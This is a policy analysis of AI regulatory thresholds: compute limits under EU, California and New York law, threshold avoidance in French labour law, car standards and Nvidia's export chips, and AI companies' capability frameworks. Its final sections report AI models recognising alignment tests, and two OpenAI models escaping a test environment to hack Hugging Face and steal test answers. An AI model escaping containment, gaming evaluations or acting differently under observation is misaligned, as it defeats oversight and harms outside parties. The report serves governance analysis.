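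SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation. A developer whose model passes 10^26 operations can't escape the law by arguing that the model is harmless, and the state can't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less compute. The legislature acknowledged the second gap in its findings, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

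The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead identified large developers by how much they spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amended version that replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* now repeat California's word for word.

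The consequences still differ between the two states. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The same definition that leads to a publishing duty in California therefore sets a condition for doing business in New York, which gives a developer more reason to contest it.

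Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and might modify itself in ways that escape human control. A court would have the same trouble interpreting "most" here as in OpenAI's charter.

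### Numbers are rare elsewhere

Most other governments that define general-purpose AI do so only in words. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. Seventeen of the twenty defined general-purpose AI or a related category such as generative AI. Fifteen of these relied on a written description, on the kind of content a model produces, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea added a numerical threshold and a power to designate models.

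Many of the descriptions don't address generality. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, for example, define generative AI by its output. Such a definition covers a program that writes birthday poems but could exclude a very capable model that controls laboratory equipment.

Vague wording has done little harm so far, because few of these definitions carry legal duties. Of the twenty binding laws and rules that Schwab and colleagues found, fifteen impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI. Definitions are more common in non-binding guidance and strategy papers. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and the jurisdictions it covers had less reason to set a compute threshold, since a high one would apply to few or no domestic companies.

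### Calculating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) to produce a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the formula in the Commission's guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

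Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than two-fifths of California's. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so plugging in the full count would overstate their compute.

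A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming a top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 46% utilisation, the same model would be just below it.

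The total also depends on which computation the law counts. Suppose a developer built a model exactly like Llama 3.1 405B, used it to generate 50 trillion tokens of text, and then trained it further on the best 5 trillion. Suppose the developer also abandoned a separate training run after 5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, because the model isn't learning.

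| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Training on the 5 trillion tokens it kept | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Writing those 5 trillion tokens | 0.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Writing the 45 trillion it threw away | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| The abandoned run | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10.3 × 10^25 |

If everything counts, the developer has passed 10^26. California's law clearly covers the first two rows, which total half that amount, but it does not mention compute used to produce training data. The EU guidelines cover the first four rows, including the discarded text, because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best tenth. They would probably exclude the abandoned run, since they leave out compute that helps only through what people learn from it. The run would count if the developer reused its parameters.

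Other exclusions in the guidelines could also change the total a great deal. If the developer made its synthetic text public, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the EU total would fall back to 5.0 × 10^25. A developer also doesn't have to count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model can then stay below the threshold even though some of its ability came from a model trained with compute above it.

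For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower count that includes only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters. A model near 10^25 therefore has two official totals, and only the broader one determines whether it has crossed the threshold.

Developers may choose how they estimate compute, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission still asks for two significant figures in a notification, which is more precision than such an estimate can support. The margin matters little for models far from the threshold, but it will matter to developers that plan their training to end just below it.

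### Why lawmakers chose compute

A compute threshold can apply before a model exists, while a test of abilities comes later, when a dangerous model may already be in use or stolen. The Commission also wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, and compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number.

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so it can rank models differently than size alone would. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, below the guidelines' threshold, and one with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23, above it. The smaller model was trained on almost eleven times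 as much data.

Compute is harder for outsiders to check, but the Commission can demand a developer's records and fine the developer for withholding them. The parties to a private contract could not do this to a third company.

The main objection is that compute is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need 4 × 10^25 in 2027. California's law would cover the 2025 model but not an equally capable one trained two years later. The case of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that this is already happening. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after release, when it may spend hours reasoning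 about one problem.

A defender of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still want one as a first filter. The threshold would only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests would then assess their abilities. The EU's law follows this pattern, at least as written, because a developer can rebut the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can designate models below it. California's law has no second stage, but wrongly covering a model there creates little more than paperwork for its developer. The argument is weaker where crossing the threshold is decisive by itself, as in a contract that ends a licence at 10^26 FLOP. A first filter also misses a capable model that stays below the threshold, unless someone outside the company notices it.

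### How many models are above each threshold

If each chip again sustains 10^15 operations a second, a developer could reach 10^23 FLOP in twelve days with 100 chips, 10^25 with 10,000 and 10^26 with 100,000.

The lowest threshold, 10^23, covers even small models. The Commission used eight models with fewer than 4 billion parameters as examples, and six are clearly above the threshold and one is almost exactly on it. The consultation draft had proposed a lower figure, but the Commission raised it after concluding that the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the law should cover.

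The 10^25 threshold was meant to cover very few models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros and said only a handful of companies were developing them. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Epoch AI similarly projects about thirty models above 10^26, and therefore above 10^25, by the start of 2027. California's 10^26 threshold, only a year after it became law, may therefore cover about as many models as the EU expected its own to cover.

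### Who can change the number

The Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Bertuzzi writes that experts and EU governments have urged an update but that the Commission has not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. The consolidated text of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the original figure.

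California moves more slowly, but its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The legislature can then change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria resemble Schuett's and make it hard to replace compute with a test of abilities, because a model's abilities can't be tested until it is trained. Developers know their revenue in advance, and auditors can check it, but revenue does not measure the model.

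Either government would have to decide what updating its threshold is meant to achieve. It could raise the threshold to limit how many models are covered as developers buy more chips, or lower it to cover smaller models that gain dangerous abilities through better training methods. The EU's wording favours a higher threshold because it targets the most advanced models of the day. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though its capabilities had not changed.

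## What do firms do when a rule draws a line?

A developer that plans to train a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP knows that the EU's heavier duties start there. It can accept the duties, make the training run smaller, or report less compute than it used. An inequality describes the choice. A firm that cares only about money changes its legal status when

G > C + p × F

where G is what the firm gains from the new status, C is what the change costs, p is the chance that an authority detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty.

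Suppose the duties would cost the developer €20 million and its worldwide turnover is €2 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would then be €60 million. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Choice | Gain | Cost of the change | Expected penalty | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the run by a tenth and sell a weaker model | €20m | €50m | €0 | No |
| Shrink the run by a hundredth | €20m | €1m | €0 | Yes |
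| Under-report, with a 25% chance of a fine | €20m | €0 | €15m | Yes |
| Under-report, with a 50% chance of a fine | €20m | €0 | €30m | No |

Doubling the fine would make lying unprofitable even at a 25% chance of detection. It would not deter a developer from shrinking its training run by 1% to get under the threshold, because that is lawful. Shrinking a run costs more the further the firm is above the threshold, so a threshold mostly changes the behaviour of firms that would otherwise end up just above it.

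### Forty-nine employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Economists can look for avoidance there because they know roughly how firm sizes would be distributed without the threshold. The number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They compared the real firm sizes with those predicted by a model in which better managers run larger firms, and found more firms than predicted just below 50 employees and fewer just above. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the laws that apply from 50 employees cost employers the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

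Firms that stop growing bear only part of the cost. In an earlier draft, Garicano and colleagues found that workers lose the most and small firms gain. They estimated the loss to the economy at less than 1% of GDP if wages adjust freely, but more than 5% if wages can't fall.

A bulge at 49 employees can include firms that got there in different ways. One employer may have turned down orders, while another used contractors or hired its next ten people through a second company. The law affects these firms' workers differently, but the firms all look the same in a count of employees.

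### Heavier cars and taller sedans

Japan's fuel economy standards loosen in steps as vehicle weight rises. A manufacturer whose car is a few kilograms short of the next step can therefore get an easier target by adding weight, which makes the car burn more fuel.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested whether manufacturers did this. Their data cover ten years and two rule changes, according to a summary by E2e, an energy research group. Cars cluster at the weights where the target drops. These weights have no engineering significance, so it is hard to think of another explanation. Ito and Sallee also compared cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, after the government introduced a subsidy for cars that beat their targets, to see how manufacturers traded weight against fuel economy.

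In a conference draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of Japanese vehicles cluster at the steps. They estimated that the added weight does $1,500 of harm to other people for each altered car, or $700 million a year in total, which implies about 470,000 altered cars a year.

The United States has long set looser fuel economy standards for light trucks than for cars. In 2004 Subaru announced that it was raising the ground clearance of its Outback sedan, which made the sedan a light truck under the regulations. Chrysler's PT Cruiser looked like a small car but counted as a truck because its owner could remove the rear seats and leave a flat load floor. Newer American standards also depend on a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area between its wheels, which gives manufacturers a reason to make vehicles larger.

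Tariff law gave Ford the opposite incentive, to have its vans classed as passenger vehicles rather than trucks. The United States charges 25% on imported trucks and, at the time, charged 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. A federal appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $365 million. Ford's label was much harder to defend than Subaru's because the seats were there only for the inspection, while Subaru's buyers kept the taller car.

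### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

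The agency included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave those chips idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that failed either one was exempt.

Nvidia's A100 had a link speed of exactly 600 and a score just under 5,000. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, with the same processing power and a link speed of 400. It later adapted its newer chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher speed, so Nvidia could not have complied by using a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

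| Chip | Processing score (approximate) | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed, case-by-case review since January 2026 |

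The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, partly by writing software that made better use of the links. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the limits that October, that chips the original rule didn't cover could train AI models almost as well as those it did.

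The revision dropped the link speed test and kept the threshold of 4,800 for the score, now called "total processing performance". It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the agency wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. If a buyer replaced a chip that scores 4,800 with three that each score 1,600 and measure 250 square millimetres, each would have a density of 6.4. That is above the new limit of 5.92 for chips with that score, so all three would need a licence. A designer could lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but silicon is expensive, so the density test raises C in the inequality.

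Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. But based on Nvidia's published specifications, both chips scored above 4,800, so dropping the link-speed test was enough to capture them.

The 2023 rule exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", to avoid affecting video gamers. A company can quickly change how it markets a chip, so the agency limited the exemption to chips that score below 4,800.

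Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the revised rule's lower tier of controls. That tier started at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2, and the H20 scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9. It was therefore far weaker than the H100 at training, but it had faster memory, which matters more for answering users than for training. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, bringing back a measure the agency had dropped eighteen months earlier. That summer the government agreed to license the chip.

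### From limits to licences

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for much stronger chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the agency seems to have set the limit to fit existing products.

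Several conditions in the 2026 policy make it hard to repeat the A800. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule. The exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory tests samples that it picks itself. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so the company couldn't ship any there.

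The United States approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping, but China has restricted imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

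Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers abroad. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

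The November rule counts data centres that share work over a network together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings. It also applies if an operator changes customers after the chips arrive. Because of concern about diversion, the United States now also requires licences for these chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

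### A month against a year

| Regulator's move | Firm's response | Delay | Regulator's next move | Further delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First limits, October 2022 | A800, by early November 2022 | 1 month | Revised limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Revised limits, October 2023 | H20, on sale by early 2024 | About 4 months | Licence for the H20, April 2025 | About 14 months |
| Report of Chinese use of foreign data centres, October 2023 | Already under way | None | Remote access rule, November 2026 | 37 months |

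The table makes Nvidia look a little faster than it was. The government had warned the company in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. The A800 was also an existing chip modified to have slower links, and a completely new design would have taken years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could not easily have both moved faster and consulted more widely on its 2022 rule. Companies complained that the rule was too complex and came without enough notice. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It put the rule into force almost at once and dealt with 43 sets of comments in the revision a year later. Most of the lost time therefore came after publication, while the bureau found out what the rule had missed and agreed on a remedy.

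A firm that redesigns its product to avoid a rule keeps profiting until the regulator responds. If a redesigned chip cost $200 million to develop and earned $1.5 billion a year in profit, it would pay for itself in about seven weeks, so a regulator that took eleven months to respond would be far too slow to discourage the redesign. The firm still takes a risk, because it can't predict when the rule will change. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 decision, mostly for chips and components it could no longer sell.

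### Changes that move a model across a line

The A800 is a clear case of lawful avoidance because it appeared just after the rule, it fell just below a limit, and its slower links didn't benefit the customer. Public evidence about AI models doesn't yet show the same pattern, but it would be hard to find. Garicano and colleagues could study every firm in France, but only a few dozen models are near the legal thresholds, and many developers don't publish their training compute. The EU also accepts estimates that are off by 30%, which would blur any cluster of models just below 10^25.

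**Training on a larger model's outputs.** Developers have a commercial reason to use this technique, called distillation, as well as the legal reason created by the EU's exclusion for it. Google researchers described it in 2015, years before any compute threshold, as a way to make models cheaper to run. The sizes of many small models also suggest that developers want to reduce running costs. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer that only wanted to stay under the threshold would have made the model larger.

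**More computation at the time of use.** The legal thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to reason after release. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, when the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was in force. The timing would fit avoidance, but the performance gains could also explain the release, since longer reasoning greatly improved the model's scores in mathematics and programming. GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5, is even harder to explain as avoidance, because OpenAI released it in August 2025, after President Trump had revoked the federal threshold and before California adopted its own.

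**Modification by another company.** Businesses adapt existing models because training one from scratch costs far more. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that adapts Llama 3.1 405B becomes a provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. Companies that adapt a model to legal documents or to Finnish use a tiny fraction of that, so they have no reason to trim their training to stay below the limit. A company with a much larger budget might trim its training, but there is no public example of this.

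**Purely internal use.** Developers test models before they sell them, and some models are too expensive to offer to the public. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model with that ability for several months. Research and cost are enough to explain such delays. Keeping a model internal is also the change outsiders are least able to check, because they may not know the model exists.

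There is evidence that firms use corporate structure to avoid rules, though it concerns chips rather than models. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips and were running data centres abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore is weak evidence of avoidance, since a company may want to be near its customers. The agency looked at where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it didn't have to judge each company's motives.

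That approach works only if exporters know it is in force. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce a newer set of chip rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a year later the agency had to issue guidance that the older requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applied. California's revenue test closes a similar gap by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

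### Claiming a higher category

Some companies gain from being above the line. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI could have escaped Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI. A start-up can attract investors and staff by describing its product more grandly. Such a claim costs almost nothing to make, so C is close to zero, and the penalty is often small too. In March 2024, two investment advisers that had made false claims about their use of AI settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a combined $400,000.

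A claim that overstates a model's abilities should be easier to disprove than one that understates them, because a model can underperform on purpose but can't do a job that is beyond it. This holds only if the claim is specific. Nobody could test OpenAI's welcome to the "AGI era", because it named no task the model might fail.

Governments also use grander labels. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the restricted products "super intelligence (SI) chips" in its announcement of the remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Earlier rules called these advanced computing chips. The new name doesn't change who needs a licence, because the rule still depends on processing scores. It could matter to a company whose contract referred to "superintelligence" without defining it, since the other side could now cite a government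 document that uses the word for hardware already on sale.

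## Who decides that a dangerous capability has been reached?

A regulator can work out a model's training compute from the developer's records, but to find out whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, someone has to test it and judge the results. The leading AI companies do both for their own models, and they also write the thresholds they judge the models against.

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability in an AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set such thresholds in the safety frameworks they have published since 2023. Each framework names a few dangers, describes the abilities that would create them, and promises precautions for any model that has those abilities. The promises were voluntary, but California and the EU have since given some of them legal force.

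### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI decides for itself whether its models have reached a dangerous capability threshold. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, it can commission outside studies or ask experts to probe the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. No score is binding, because the finding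 also reflects "holistic judgment". In Kaplow's terms, the test scores are rules but the threshold is a standard.

OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, since better tools may later bring out more. Thresholds based on tests are even less certain when models recognise that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

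Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision about risk, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

### How much faster is too fast?

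All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests, security research, published risk reports with outside review |
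| OpenAI, High | The same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review |
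| Google DeepMind, upper | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

Anthropic's policy explains what doubling the speed of research means. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed they would make two years' progress in one, so the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At OpenAI's fivefold speed, it would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold for research speed and still far from OpenAI's.

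OpenAI's test of speed would also be met late, because the faster pace has to last "several months". Before the test was met, OpenAI would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace if "several" means three, or almost three years of progress if it means seven. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement, so nobody can time one. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3, but an assessor can't use that example to judge whether the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 was as large. The other half of the Critical definition, a superhuman research agent, could be met earlier, but it has no numerical threshold.

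Anthropic's definition leaves more room for judgment. It applies if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling, and if AI plausibly caused much of it. An expectation can give early warning, but outsiders can't check it as they could a measurement. The baseline is also open to argument. Anthropic has to compare its progress with the fastest extended period in which AI contributed little to the research, so someone has to decide when that period ended.

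Company statistics don't settle these questions. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its researchers used 3.1 "agent-workdays" of AI effort for every day of human work, and that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The High threshold is roughly equivalent to an assistant for every researcher, which sounds close to both claims, but it depends on how much the agents improve the research. An agent-workday measures how much work they do. Three agents that repeat each other's failed experiments would add agent-workdays without improving the research.

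### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law leaves each company to write its own thresholds.

Suppose one developer's framework promises to stop training if a model scores above 80% on a named hacking test, and another's promises "appropriate measures" if a model's abilities warrant them. Both models score 85%, and both developers carry on training. The first developer has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second can argue that its existing measures were appropriate. SB 53 therefore exposes the more precise developer to more legal risk, although the precise promise is more useful to the public.

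A developer can also change the promises in its framework, so a company that expects to cross a threshold can lawfully rewrite the threshold first. The law requires the developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but not to obtain anyone's consent. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many such changes may be improvements, and a framework that could never change would soon be out of date.

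The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less discretion. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, companies define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and send their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can question wording that the public may never see.

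OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal promises in documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The top cybersecurity level has almost the same wording in both OpenAI documents but different consequences. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the legal document, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but only implies that it would stop developing it. For AI research, none of the legal document's risk levels corresponds to the fivefold speed-up. The nearest one describes a model "superior to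 the most expert humans in executing most complex projects".

A company can have an innocent reason to keep its legal compliance document separate from its own safety policy, because the two may cover harms of different sizes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's own policy covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives a similar reason for handling legal requirements in separate documents. But the separation makes it harder to argue that a company breaks the law when it breaks a stricter promise in its own policy.

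### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework's wording under SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

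The Preparedness Framework's table of requirements for a model rated High for cybersecurity includes safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. These safeguards are protections in case the model deceives its developers or works against them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had skipped them and so violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

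The dispute is about two neighbouring columns of the table. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. The risks column explains that a model with strong hacking skills could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI applied that autonomy condition to the safeguards requirement as well. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the requirement itself is unconditional. But the wording had puzzled at least one careful reader long before any company gained from the confusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, listed the misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High rating but qualified this with "probably".

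OpenAI had then had about ten months to correct the wording, and it published its clarification with the model whose release depended on it.

OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It assumed the model was dangerous at hacking although the evidence was not definitive, but assumed it was safe on autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" that ability in indirect tests and internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

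The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling has become public. The disputed clause therefore still had no official interpretation after the law's first test.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was unreleased. The models reportedly acted on their own for days, so Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards from the February dispute were now.

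Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework defines that level in two ways. A model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the hack, but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for doubt, since the models might also have had to show that they could take over the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer the question when Nolan (2026) asked it for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*. The framework's second definition doesn't depend on the severity of the flaws, so doubt about severity alone would not have ruled out a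 Critical rating.

OpenAI moved faster with Astra, a newer model that had no part in the hack. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that was not done under stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

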